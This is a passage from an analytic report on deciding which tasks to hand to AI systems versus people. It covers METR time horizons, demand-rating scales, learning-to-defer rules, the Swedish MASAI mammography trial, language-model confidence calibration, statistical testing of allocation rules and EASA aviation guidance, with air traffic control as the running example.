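METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public AI systems now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That may not be enough reason to give such a system every task that takes a person less than 27 hours.

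Suppose its success falls with task length as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, with a β of 1. If the tasks are spread evenly between zero and 27 hours, the average success rate is the natural logarithm of 2, or 69%. Almost a third of the delegated tasks would fail. Requiring more reliability shortens the tasks dramatically:

| Required chance of success | Longest task for a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
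| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.6 minutes |

The bottom rows are only an illustration, because the curve may have a different shape at such high success rates. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably.

Air traffic control needs a machine that gets through more than 99% of hours without an error. By Murphy's formula, controllers with 20 aircraft have an operational error in about 0.38% of hours, so a machine that had one in 1% of hours would err 2.6 times as often.

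The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks from the update that need judgement. AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

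Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is also large in ordinary research work. At 80% success, estimates of METR's horizon were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These METR estimates are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a much smaller gap would make a limit taken from METR's tasks unsafe for a company's own tasks.

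### Rating the demands of a task

Measuring difficulty by the time a person needs combines every kind of difficulty into one number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding what other people believe, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two are for how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. The paper defines the amount of work by the time a competent person needs, so this one scale is roughly the same as METR's whole measure of difficulty.

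Each scale runs from 0, where the task doesn't need the ability at all, to 5 or more. A written rubric describes every level and gives three examples. For example, a question about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it while she is away may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with quantities. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard test sets). On a sample, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.

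The researchers then tested 15 AI systems on the questions and estimated each system's ability on each scale. A system's ability is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science, so it will probably fail a question that demands level 5 on this scale, however good it is at logic. A single total of the question's demands would hide this, because low demands on other scales would offset the high one.

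To predict individual failures, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each AI system. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and the chance of answering wrongly by guessing. They measured its success by AUROC, which is the chance that a question the system gets right receives a higher prediction than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares it with a language model trained on the text of the questions and with a simpler method based on the words they contain:

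| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the complexity ratings predict errors no better than the trained language model does. The ratings do better on new material, where methods that learn from wording lose more of their accuracy. This matters for delegation because much of the work a manager wants to hand over will differ from the tests.

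If the predictions for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 means that a manager who wanted to catch 80% of the failures would have to withhold from the system about 46% of the questions it would have answered correctly. With an AUROC of 0.84, it would be about 29%. The ratings can reduce the number of errors, but at this level of accuracy they would either let many through or leave people with much of the work.

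The drop was largest for systems trained to reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the strongest systems fail. Anyone who used these questions to fit a score to today's much stronger systems would face the same shortage. The scales also cover only text, so they miss one of the main causes of machine errors on tasks people find easy.

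### Errors on questions that people find easy

A difficulty scale suggests that a system that can handle hard tasks will be safe with easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this with 544 questions, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four similar versions. At least three out of four people had answered the original version in each group correctly.

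The five best of 18 AI systems answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then required a system to answer all four versions in each group correctly four times each. On average, the five systems did this for only 86% of the groups.

If a system with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because the errors are concentrated on certain questions. The best system, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries. When it got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong again, so repeating the question would rarely have exposed a mistake.

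Concentrated errors should be easier to predict than random ones, but a complexity score would have to identify the right questions. In most groups where one of the better systems failed, it failed only one of the four versions. In one group about positions in space, 15 of the 18 systems failed the same version. Systems answered that version wrong 78 times out of 108, compared with 11 times out of 324 for the other three. All four versions require the same skill and were meant to be equally difficult, so a rubric would probably rate them almost the same. Another AI system's mistakes would have predicted these failures better than any description of the task.

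Human difficulty with a type of question is also a poor warning sign that AI systems will get it wrong. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between people's accuracy and the systems' accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the systems almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the types people did best on and the systems did worst on. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the systems' wrong answers.

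The 86% is not an error rate for everyday work, because the study included only questions that had made at least one AI system fail. The study also calculated people's accuracy on a larger set of questions than the systems', so only the order of the types can be compared. It didn't test people for consistency. Individual people answered 91% of the original versions correctly, below the best systems' scores on a single try, so they might not have given 16 correct answers in a row either.

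The negative correlation and METR's result that tasks get harder for machines as they take people longer can both hold, because the two studies covered different tasks. METR compared tasks of a few seconds with tasks of many hours, and most of its longer tasks need no vision. Kelly and colleagues looked only at short questions, more than half of which include an image. Human difficulty seems to predict machine difficulty reasonably well over a very wide range of tasks but poorly among easy tasks, where a rule that delegates easy tasks would rely on it.

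### What a score for one machine needs

The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest starting by rating tasks on several demands, then fitting the weights of those demands to the machine's failures. The ratings would have to include demands that people hardly notice, such as finding a partly hidden object in a picture. They should also cover how messy the task is, because a machine can perform differently on a tidy test question than on the same problem in the middle of a project. For a machine with a limited set of actions, the score also has to include something like the Maneuver Option metric, which checks whether any of those actions would work.

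The machine's settings also matter. Many AI systems let the user choose how much they reason before answering. When Kelly and colleagues reduced this setting for Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of mathematical and rule-following groups it answered consistently fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On visual questions the share fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A manager who lowered the setting to save money would therefore have to fit the score again, even though the system was the same.

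A score based only on features of the task can estimate how often the machine will fail in a group of similar cases, but it often can't tell which case will fail. Even a good score will probably miss failures that occur only on particular versions of a question. To find them, engineers have to run the machine repeatedly on cases like those it will handle, with small variations. The machine's own confidence might flag some of the failures that this testing misses.

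A score of this kind also goes out of date quickly. If horizons double every 3.6 months and β is 1, the odds of success on a given task also double in that time. A task with a 50% chance of success today would have a 67% chance after one doubling and a 91% chance after a year. A limit on the length of delegated tasks set a year ago would then be about ten times too short.

In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured, about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours. The uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few hard tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the test to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. The tests needed to update a score can therefore become outdated too.

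Progress is also uneven, so a manager can't just multiply the old limit by ten. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 50% of Kelly and colleagues' groups consistently, and Fable 5.2 answered 74%. The more expensive version in a family isn't always more reliable, though. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86%, while Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 81%. A new system that does better on average may still fail at tasks its predecessor could handle. The safe course is to repeat the tests whenever the system or its settings change. New versions arrive every few months, so a score may need refitting several times a year, far more often than a sector's airspace or procedures are likely to change.

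## Allocating by the expected error of person and machine

A score fitted to a machine's failures estimates how likely the machine is to get a case wrong. But the person might get it wrong too, and a hard case should still go to the machine if the person would do worse. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) argues that automating a task well depends on estimating both the machine's error and the person's for each case.

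### Chow's rule

An older rule considers only the machine. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way for a machine to choose between answering and declining to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs c, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the machine's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. The machine should therefore:

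answer if p > 1 − c, and otherwise decline

If c is 0.2, the machine answers only when p, its probability of being right, is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of this threshold p falls. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so a machine with rather inaccurate probabilities can still decide correctly most of the time. An error in p changes the decision only if it moves p across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and a separate threshold for each class of answer does better.

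Chow's rule also charges the same c for every case, as if it made no difference who handles the cases the machine declines.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Their approach, learning to defer, therefore replaces the fixed penalty for deferring with the loss expected if this particular person decides this particular case.

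For a case with features x, let m(x) be the chance that the machine gets it wrong, h(x) the chance that the person does, and t(x) the minutes the person would need. Let L be the cost of an error, also in minutes of the person's time. The case should go to the person if:

L × m(x) > L × h(x) + t(x)

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that when only errors are penalized, the best rule is to defer unless the machine is more likely than the person to be right. The paper's method also allows an added penalty for asking the person, which is t(x)/L here. If h and t are the same for every case, the formula reduces to Chow's rule with c = h + t/L.

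Nobody knows m(x) and h(x), so software has to estimate them from past cases that record both the person's answer and the correct one. The obvious method is to train the machine first, then compare its estimated reliability with the person's. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail if the machine can learn only simple patterns. In their example, the person is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and a machine trained on both groups fits neither well. Training the machine together with the deferral rule allows the rule to leave the larger group to the person and the machine to fit the smaller one.

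### Four flights, two rules

The following error rates are invented. An error costs as much as 1,000 minutes of the controller's time, a simple flight takes the controller 1 minute and a complex one takes 4. Costs are in minutes:

| Flight | Machine's error rate | Person's error rate | Cost with machine | Cost with person | Complexity threshold chooses | Expected cost chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
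| Simple, routine | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 | 3 | Machine | Machine |
| Simple, off its flight plan | 2% | 0.2% | 20 | 3 | Machine | Person |
| Complex, many predictable crossings | 0.5% | 1% | 5 | 14 | Person | Machine |
| Complex, with an emergency | 10% | 2% | 100 | 24 | Person | Person |

The two rules assign the second and third flights differently. With one flight of each kind, the complexity threshold loses 59 minutes in total and the expected-cost rule loses 33. Leaving all four flights to the controller would lose 44, so the threshold is worse here than no automation.

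The mix of traffic can change this. If 97 of every 100 flights are simple and routine, and one is of each of the other three kinds, leaving every flight to the controller loses 332 minutes, compared with 155 under the threshold and 129 under the expected-cost rule. The threshold then achieves most of the possible reduction, although it still sends the wrong flights to the machine.

### When a complexity threshold is enough

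A complexity threshold gives the same answer as the expected-cost rule if the cost of the machine's errors rises faster with complexity than the cost of using the person. The rule then assigns tasks to the machine up to some complexity score and to the person above it.

Suppose the person's error rate is 0.1% times the number of relevant flights, n, and the machine's is 0.02% times n². With 2 relevant flights, the person errs in 0.2% of cases and the machine in 0.08%. With 10, the rates are 1% and 2%. The rates are equal at n = 5, so a threshold of 5 would be right if only errors mattered. If each relevant flight also takes the controller 0.4 minutes, and an error still counts as a loss of 1,000 minutes, the expected loss is 1.4n minutes for the person and 0.2n² minutes for the machine. These are equal at n = 7, so the threshold should rise to 7.

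If complexity raised the person's errors faster than the machine's, the machine should take the complex flights and the person the simple ones. Maastricht's plan to keep complex flights with controllers would then be backwards. Murphy's data show how steeply controllers' errors rise with traffic, but there is no comparable curve for automation in the same airspace. A single threshold also relies on flights with the same score being about equally hard for the machine, but the machine's error rates on the two simple flights in the table differ by a factor of 20.

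### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence about allocating tasks by a machine's estimate is much stronger in breast cancer screening than in air traffic control. In the standard European procedure, two radiologists read every set of breast images. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could identify which sets need only one radiologist.

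The trial described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every woman's images without AI. In the other, an AI system gave each woman's images a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the scores and, for the riskier images, could turn on marks highlighting suspicious spots. When the AI system failed to produce a score, which happened for 0.7% of the women, the images got the standard reading by two radiologists.

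Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
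|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. A person still read every image, so the rule could not have cut the number of readings by much more than half. The trial therefore compares one radiologist plus an AI system with two radiologists, and does not test a machine deciding alone.

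The result for interval cancers is reassuring but less precise. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out a 20% increase, the researchers' preset limit, but doesn't establish a reduction. Sánchez (2026) adds in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

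The trial can't show how much the allocation contributed, because the AI system also helped the radiologists read the images. Removing a second reader is unlikely to reveal more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the AI's scores and marks. The radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues argue that leaving the final decision to radiologists kept false positives low.

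MASAI's score is closer than a complexity score to an expected-cost rule, because a second reading is most valuable where there may be a cancer to miss. But the score estimates the chance of cancer, not the chance that the first radiologist will overlook it. In Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader.

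A second reader might not have helped with many of these cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that only about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs in the previous images. A greater worry is that a low score could make the only reader less careful. Sánchez cites experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In MASAI, any such effect evidently did not outweigh the benefits.

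### How well language models' confidence predicts their errors

MASAI used a score that others had already tested on many screening images, but for a language model on a new kind of task, the easiest estimate to get is the model's stated confidence. That confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It ranks well if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Chow's rule requires calibration, at least near the threshold, but a manager who wants to send the least certain tenth of cases to a person needs only good ranking.

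*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a model's stated chance of success can be from its actual success rate. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then to attempt them. On the 87 valid problems, its average stated chance was 62%, but it settled only 9 (10%). The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, the manager would have accepted the nine problems rated 80% or higher and expected at most two failures, but the model failed on six.

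Overconfidence is also common on ordinary work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three AI systems 100 programming tasks and asked the same systems to judge the results. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but after reviewing the finished work it estimated an average chance of success of 77%. Estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews afterwards (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.51 to 0.58), although the differences could be due to chance. Seeing a plausible solution may have made the systems more confident when they reviewed it.

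Poor calibration is the easier problem to fix. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 by rescaling its estimates to match the outcomes. But rescaling does not change the order of the tasks, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The system solved 35% of the tasks, so an estimate of 35% for every task would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between them.

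*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes an experiment in which AI systems could accept or decline programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each system could fulfil about half of the contracts. The systems chose roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many systems accepted too many contracts. An expected-cost rule that used the same estimates would also assign too much work to AI.

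Newer results vary greatly between systems. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI systems on 200 multiple-choice questions, using a score that penalizes confident mistakes. The best two scored about the same as the one person who took the test, but five scored worse than they would have by guessing every answer and stating 25% confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 82% of the time when it stated roughly 98% confidence, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under normal conditions.

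A model's confidence can predict its errors well on a narrow, familiar task. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a small model that made 89 errors on 1,218 test questions. Only 25 of those errors were among the 80% of answers it was most confident in, so checking the other 20% would have caught 72% of all the errors. *HARISSA* (2026) describes a system that avoids 32% of its wrong answers by passing 8.7% of medical exam questions to a person. That is nearly four times as many wrong answers as it would avoid by choosing the questions at random.

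### Overconfidence on unfamiliar cases

Deferring to a person is most useful when a case differs from anything the machine has handled before, but the machine's confidence is also least useful for predicting errors in those cases. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested language models on questions that depend on a definition they had not been given. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62. Asking each question ten times and checking whether the answers agreed worked no better. When the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Once the model had the definition, its stated confidence was a good predictor of errors.

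The automation in de Rooij's last experiment had a similar gap, because its rules left out the standing agreement on Amsterdam arrivals. If it had reported a confidence level, nothing in its calculations would have lowered that level for these flights. A situation feature could have caught the problem, for example by checking whether a local agreement applies to the flight and whether the software contains it.

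### When people have limited time

The formula for learning to defer does not account for limits on the person's time. In a control centre, time spent on one flight leaves less for the others, which matters more when the sector is busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models this as a queue in which the penalty for deferring a case depends on how many are already waiting.

A simple way to include this is to multiply t(x) by a weight that rises with the load. In the example with four flights, the weight was 1, and the controller got the simple flight that was off its flight plan and the complex one with an emergency. If the weight rises to 19, the total for the simple flight is 2 + 19 = 21 with the controller and 20 with the machine, so it goes to the machine even though the flight itself hasn't changed. The total for the emergency is 20 + 76 = 96 with the controller and 100 with the machine,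 so it stays with the controller.

The person's error rate can also rise with workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes the error rate depend on how much work the person has already done, and sets lower and upper limits on their total workload. These limits resemble the minimum share and the cap that de Rooij proposes for controllers.

In air traffic control, the controller's capacity is harder to manage because difficult cases tend to occur at the same time. A storm can lower the machine's confidence on a dozen flights at once and also make the controller's own flights harder. A rule that defers 10% of flights on average may defer half of them in the worst ten minutes. The centre therefore has to plan for the peak, or the machine needs a safe way to hold a flight until the controller is free.

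### Combining situation features and confidence

Confidence and complexity scores can be used to correct each other. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested AI systems that check text for false statements and found that calibration depended more on the dataset than on the system. The same stated confidence can therefore correspond to different error rates in different situations, and features of the situation can help to estimate which rate applies.

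In an example with invented numbers, a machine assigns 95% confidence to its decisions on two flights, one on an established route and one where procedures changed recently. At that confidence level, it has been right in 99% of cases of the first kind but only 85% of the second. If the controller is right in 97% of both kinds, the first flight should go to the machine and the second to the controller, but a threshold on confidence alone would treat them the same.

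One of the models by Madras and colleagues uses both the features of the case and the machine's output to determine whether to defer to a person. For air traffic, the features could include the number of relevant flights and the manoeuvres still available. For an AI system, they could be ratings of a task's demands.

An AI system's confidence may add less to good task features than one would hope. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a system to match its confidence to the outcomes of whole tasks, which cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The system learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, but had much more difficulty telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. A complexity score might already provide much of what the system learned.

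The person's side of the formula, h(x), is even harder to estimate. Controllers make operational errors too rarely to give an error rate for each kind of flight, whereas errors accumulate much faster in radiology or on exam questions. An air traffic centre would have to estimate h(x) from simulations or less serious mistakes, and if those estimates are bad, a simple complexity threshold could do better than an expected-cost rule. The estimates also become harder to update once the rule is in use, because each case then goes to either the person or the machine, and nobody sees how the other would have handled it.

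## How to test an allocation rule

The best time to compare a person with a machine is before an allocation rule goes into use, while both can still handle the same cases. A test could follow these steps:

1. Write down the rule, its threshold and the definition of an error, and leave them alone once the test has started.
2. Have the person and the machine each handle every test case without seeing what the other did.
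3. Use the two sets of results to calculate how many errors the rule would have led to. Do the same for some much simpler rules.
4. Let the person and the machine work together under the most promising rules, and also let the person work alone.
5. Make the machine fail in some of the joint runs, to see whether people notice and recover.

Once step 2 is complete, the results can be used to compare any number of rules. Suppose a test with 2,000 cases gives these invented results:

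| Cases | Number | Person wrong | Machine wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Complex | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 15 |

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Errors |
|---|---|
| Simple cases to the machine, complex cases to the person | 60 |
| Everything to the person | 55 |
| Half the cases to each, at random | 47.5 on average |
| Everything to the machine | 40 |
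| Complex cases to the machine, simple cases to the person | 35 |
| Each case to a side that gets it right, if there is one | 17 |

The first rule does worse than assigning cases by coin toss. The machine makes fewer mistakes on simple cases than on complex ones, but complexity raises its errors only threefold, while it raises the person's tenfold.

The random rule should give the machine the same share of cases as the rule under test. Otherwise a complexity rule could score higher just by sending more cases to the better performer, whether person or machine. Another simple rule uses only the task count, and gives the machine the next case whenever the person already has, say, ten. The table omits this rule because its result depends on what else the person is doing at the time. The task-count rule may be hard to beat, because several complexity scores closely follow the aircraft count.

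Nobody could use the last rule, since it requires knowing in advance whether the human or the machine will be right. But it shows the most that any rule could gain. If it still led to 38 errors, even a perfect complexity score would save only two errors compared with giving everything to the machine.

### Testing the two together

Testing the person and the AI separately may be enough for exam questions, where one case doesn't affect the next. For air traffic it is only a first check, because the difficulty of a flight depends partly on who controls the flights around it. The most dangerous conflict in Verkade's trial followed a change of control, so separate tests would not have revealed it.

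In joint runs, people will often override the rule, as Verkade's controllers did after solving the difficult part of a flight. Counting errors by who ended up with each flight would then credit the automation with the controllers' work. It is safer to compare whole runs by which rule was in force.

Veyrié and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of measurement: results such as errors and time, the person's condition, and how well the person and the machine work together. Johnson's report for NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, gives an example of the third kind. Johnson simulated an airliner's arrival under four divisions of work between pilot and automation, from highly automated to mostly manual, in scenarios that included a late descent and an unexpected tailwind. Johnson measured how often the automation interrupted the pilot, and how much monitoring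 the pilot had to do only because the automation was performing an action the pilot was responsible for.

An air traffic trial could use similar counts. For every change of control, the software should record who was controlling the flight, what instructions were pending and whether a conflict alert followed within a few minutes. It should also count conflicts in which neither the controller nor the AI acted. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues want systems to log their decisions for both routine audits and incident investigations. Testing an allocation rule also requires logging the score that led to each assignment and any decision to overrule that assignment.

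### Holding back whole days, sites and task types

If an analyst splits a month of flights at random, flights from the same storm will end up in both halves, and a threshold that happens to suit that storm will look good in the test. Holding back whole days for the test avoids this. Holding back whole sites shows whether the threshold also works in another sector, and holding back task types shows how the rule performs on kinds of tasks that weren't used to set it.

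These tests can produce very different results, so reporting them separately is better than averaging them. For example, Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings predicted AI errors less well on unfamiliar benchmarks than on familiar tasks. The number of days or sites also matters. A test at one new site is a single trial of whether the rule works elsewhere, even if it includes 10,000 flights. With five sites, an analyst can set the threshold on four, test it on the fifth and repeat until each site has been left out once.

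### When nobody sees the other outcome

Suppose managers adopt the first rule in the table without testing it. The machine then handles only simple cases and makes 10 errors per 1,000, while the person handles only complex cases and makes 50 per 1,000. The machine looks five times as reliable, although it makes twice as many errors as the person would on the same simple cases. Managers could not detect the mistake even from ten years of these records, because the records would contain no simple cases handled by the person and no complex cases handled by the machine.

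The machine's record on simple cases can't replace the missing outcomes. Automation that can only change altitude may do well on every flight it receives and still have no solution for a flight that needs a turn. There are four ways to get the missing outcomes, and each has a weakness.

Researchers can use a simulator to assign any case to either the human or the AI, including emergencies too dangerous to try in real traffic. But the results depend on how realistic the simulation is. The first Delft trial, for example, had no wind. Johnson replaced the pilot with a computer model, which made it practical to test 144 combinations of conditions, but recommends a more detailed pilot model and further checks on the measures.

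Replaying recorded traffic is more realistic, at least until the machine makes a different decision from the controller. Suppose the controller turned flight B to keep it away from flight A, and the machine would have done nothing. In the recording B turns anyway, so doing nothing looks safe. Software therefore has to simulate the traffic from the first different decision onwards.

In silent running, the machine receives live data and records what it would do while a person does the work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of Europe's latest draft guidance on AI in aviation, describes "shadow operations" of this kind as a way to gather real-world data. They carry little risk, but they share the weakness of replay, since the traffic responds only to the person. When the machine and the person disagree, experts have to judge which was right, preferably without knowing which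 answer came from the machine. Because the machine never takes control, silent running can't test hand-overs.

The most direct remedy is to ignore the rule in a small, random share of cases. If 5% of the complex cases in the table went to the machine, it would decide 50 of the 1,000 and make one or two errors. Multiplying by 20 would give an estimate of 20 or 40 errors for all 1,000 cases, when the true figure is 30. A larger share would give a better estimate but expose more cases to a possibly worse decision.

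Assigning cases at random is reasonable if someone checks the result before it takes effect, or if mistakes are easy to undo. A control centre can't assign emergencies at random. It could randomize flights just above and below the threshold, where the choice should matter least, but this would show only whether to move the threshold a little. Because flights affect one another, it would have to compare whole sessions as well as single flights. A trial that compares two complete procedures, like the Swedish mammography trial, shows which one works better overall, but not how each case would have turned out under the other procedure.

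### How many cases a rare error needs

If each case has a chance p of an error, the chance that n independent cases all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. After 300 cases without an error, the true rate could therefore still be 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error, and more if there are any:

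| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A machine with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, can still easily fail such a test, because it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. To give such a machine a good chance of passing, testers need a much longer test that allows a few errors.

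Murphy's formula gives 704 errors per million hours in a sector with 10 aircraft. Showing that automation does no worse would take about 4,260 hours without an error, or nearly six months of continuous operation. Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting milder events such as conflict alerts, but only if a rule that reduces alerts also reduces losses of separation.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If one fault in the weather data would affect every flight on the same day, 30,000 flights over 100 days are closer to 100 cases than to 30,000, and the upper bound is 3% of days. Repeating the same task also adds little evidence. The best AI system in Kelly and colleagues' study nearly always repeated its mistakes, so running 100 tasks 300 times each is a poor substitute for running 30,000 different tasks.

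A low average error rate can also hide a dangerous group of cases. If 300 of the 30,000 flights fall under a recently changed procedure, the test can show only that the error rate for those flights is below about 1 in 100. An allocation rule needs either enough test cases of each kind it sends to the machine or a reason to keep the unusual kinds with the person.

### What European guidance asks of systems that reallocate tasks

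In March 2024, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that change the division of work. At Level 2, an AI system makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. A Level 2A system follows a division of tasks that its designers set in advance, while a Level 2B system can readjust the division in real time. Even a Level 2B system can only take on tasks from a fixed list.

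Issue 02 sets nine objectives for this kind of teamwork. The system has to maintain its own representation of the situation, help the person understand the situation, and support their shared understanding. It must be able to ask the person to cross-check a decision when procedures require it. It should also propose better solutions and argue for them, accept a refusal, explain faults and their consequences, and warn a person who is making a poor decision under time pressure.

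The ninth objective requires the system to be able to change the division of tasks or accept a change. A pilot might hand over radio communication for the rest of the flight, or ask the system to do a single check. The human and the system both have to stay involved in these decisions and keep track of how well the other understands the situation. Verkade's allocator would probably have failed this objective, because it took flights away from controllers who had already started working on them.

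However, the nine objectives describe abilities, and none requires a developer to show that reallocating tasks leads to fewer errors than a fixed division. A system could have all these abilities and still move tasks at the wrong moments. EASA also requires a safety assessment, but a regulator who checked only the nine objectives would learn little about the allocation rule. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe the same difficulty for human oversight in general, noting that checklists are simple but may not work and that empirical tests take a lot of resources.

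The latest version is Proposed Issue 03, which EASA opened for comment in June 2026. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which can operate with the person at a distance or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Level 2B still means collaboration towards a shared goal, with the person able to override the system at any time. In the draft, EASA also proposes less demanding assurance, within limits, for a system that can be shown to make operations safer overall. To use that provision for an allocation rule, a developer would need to compare work under the rule with work under the existing arrangement.

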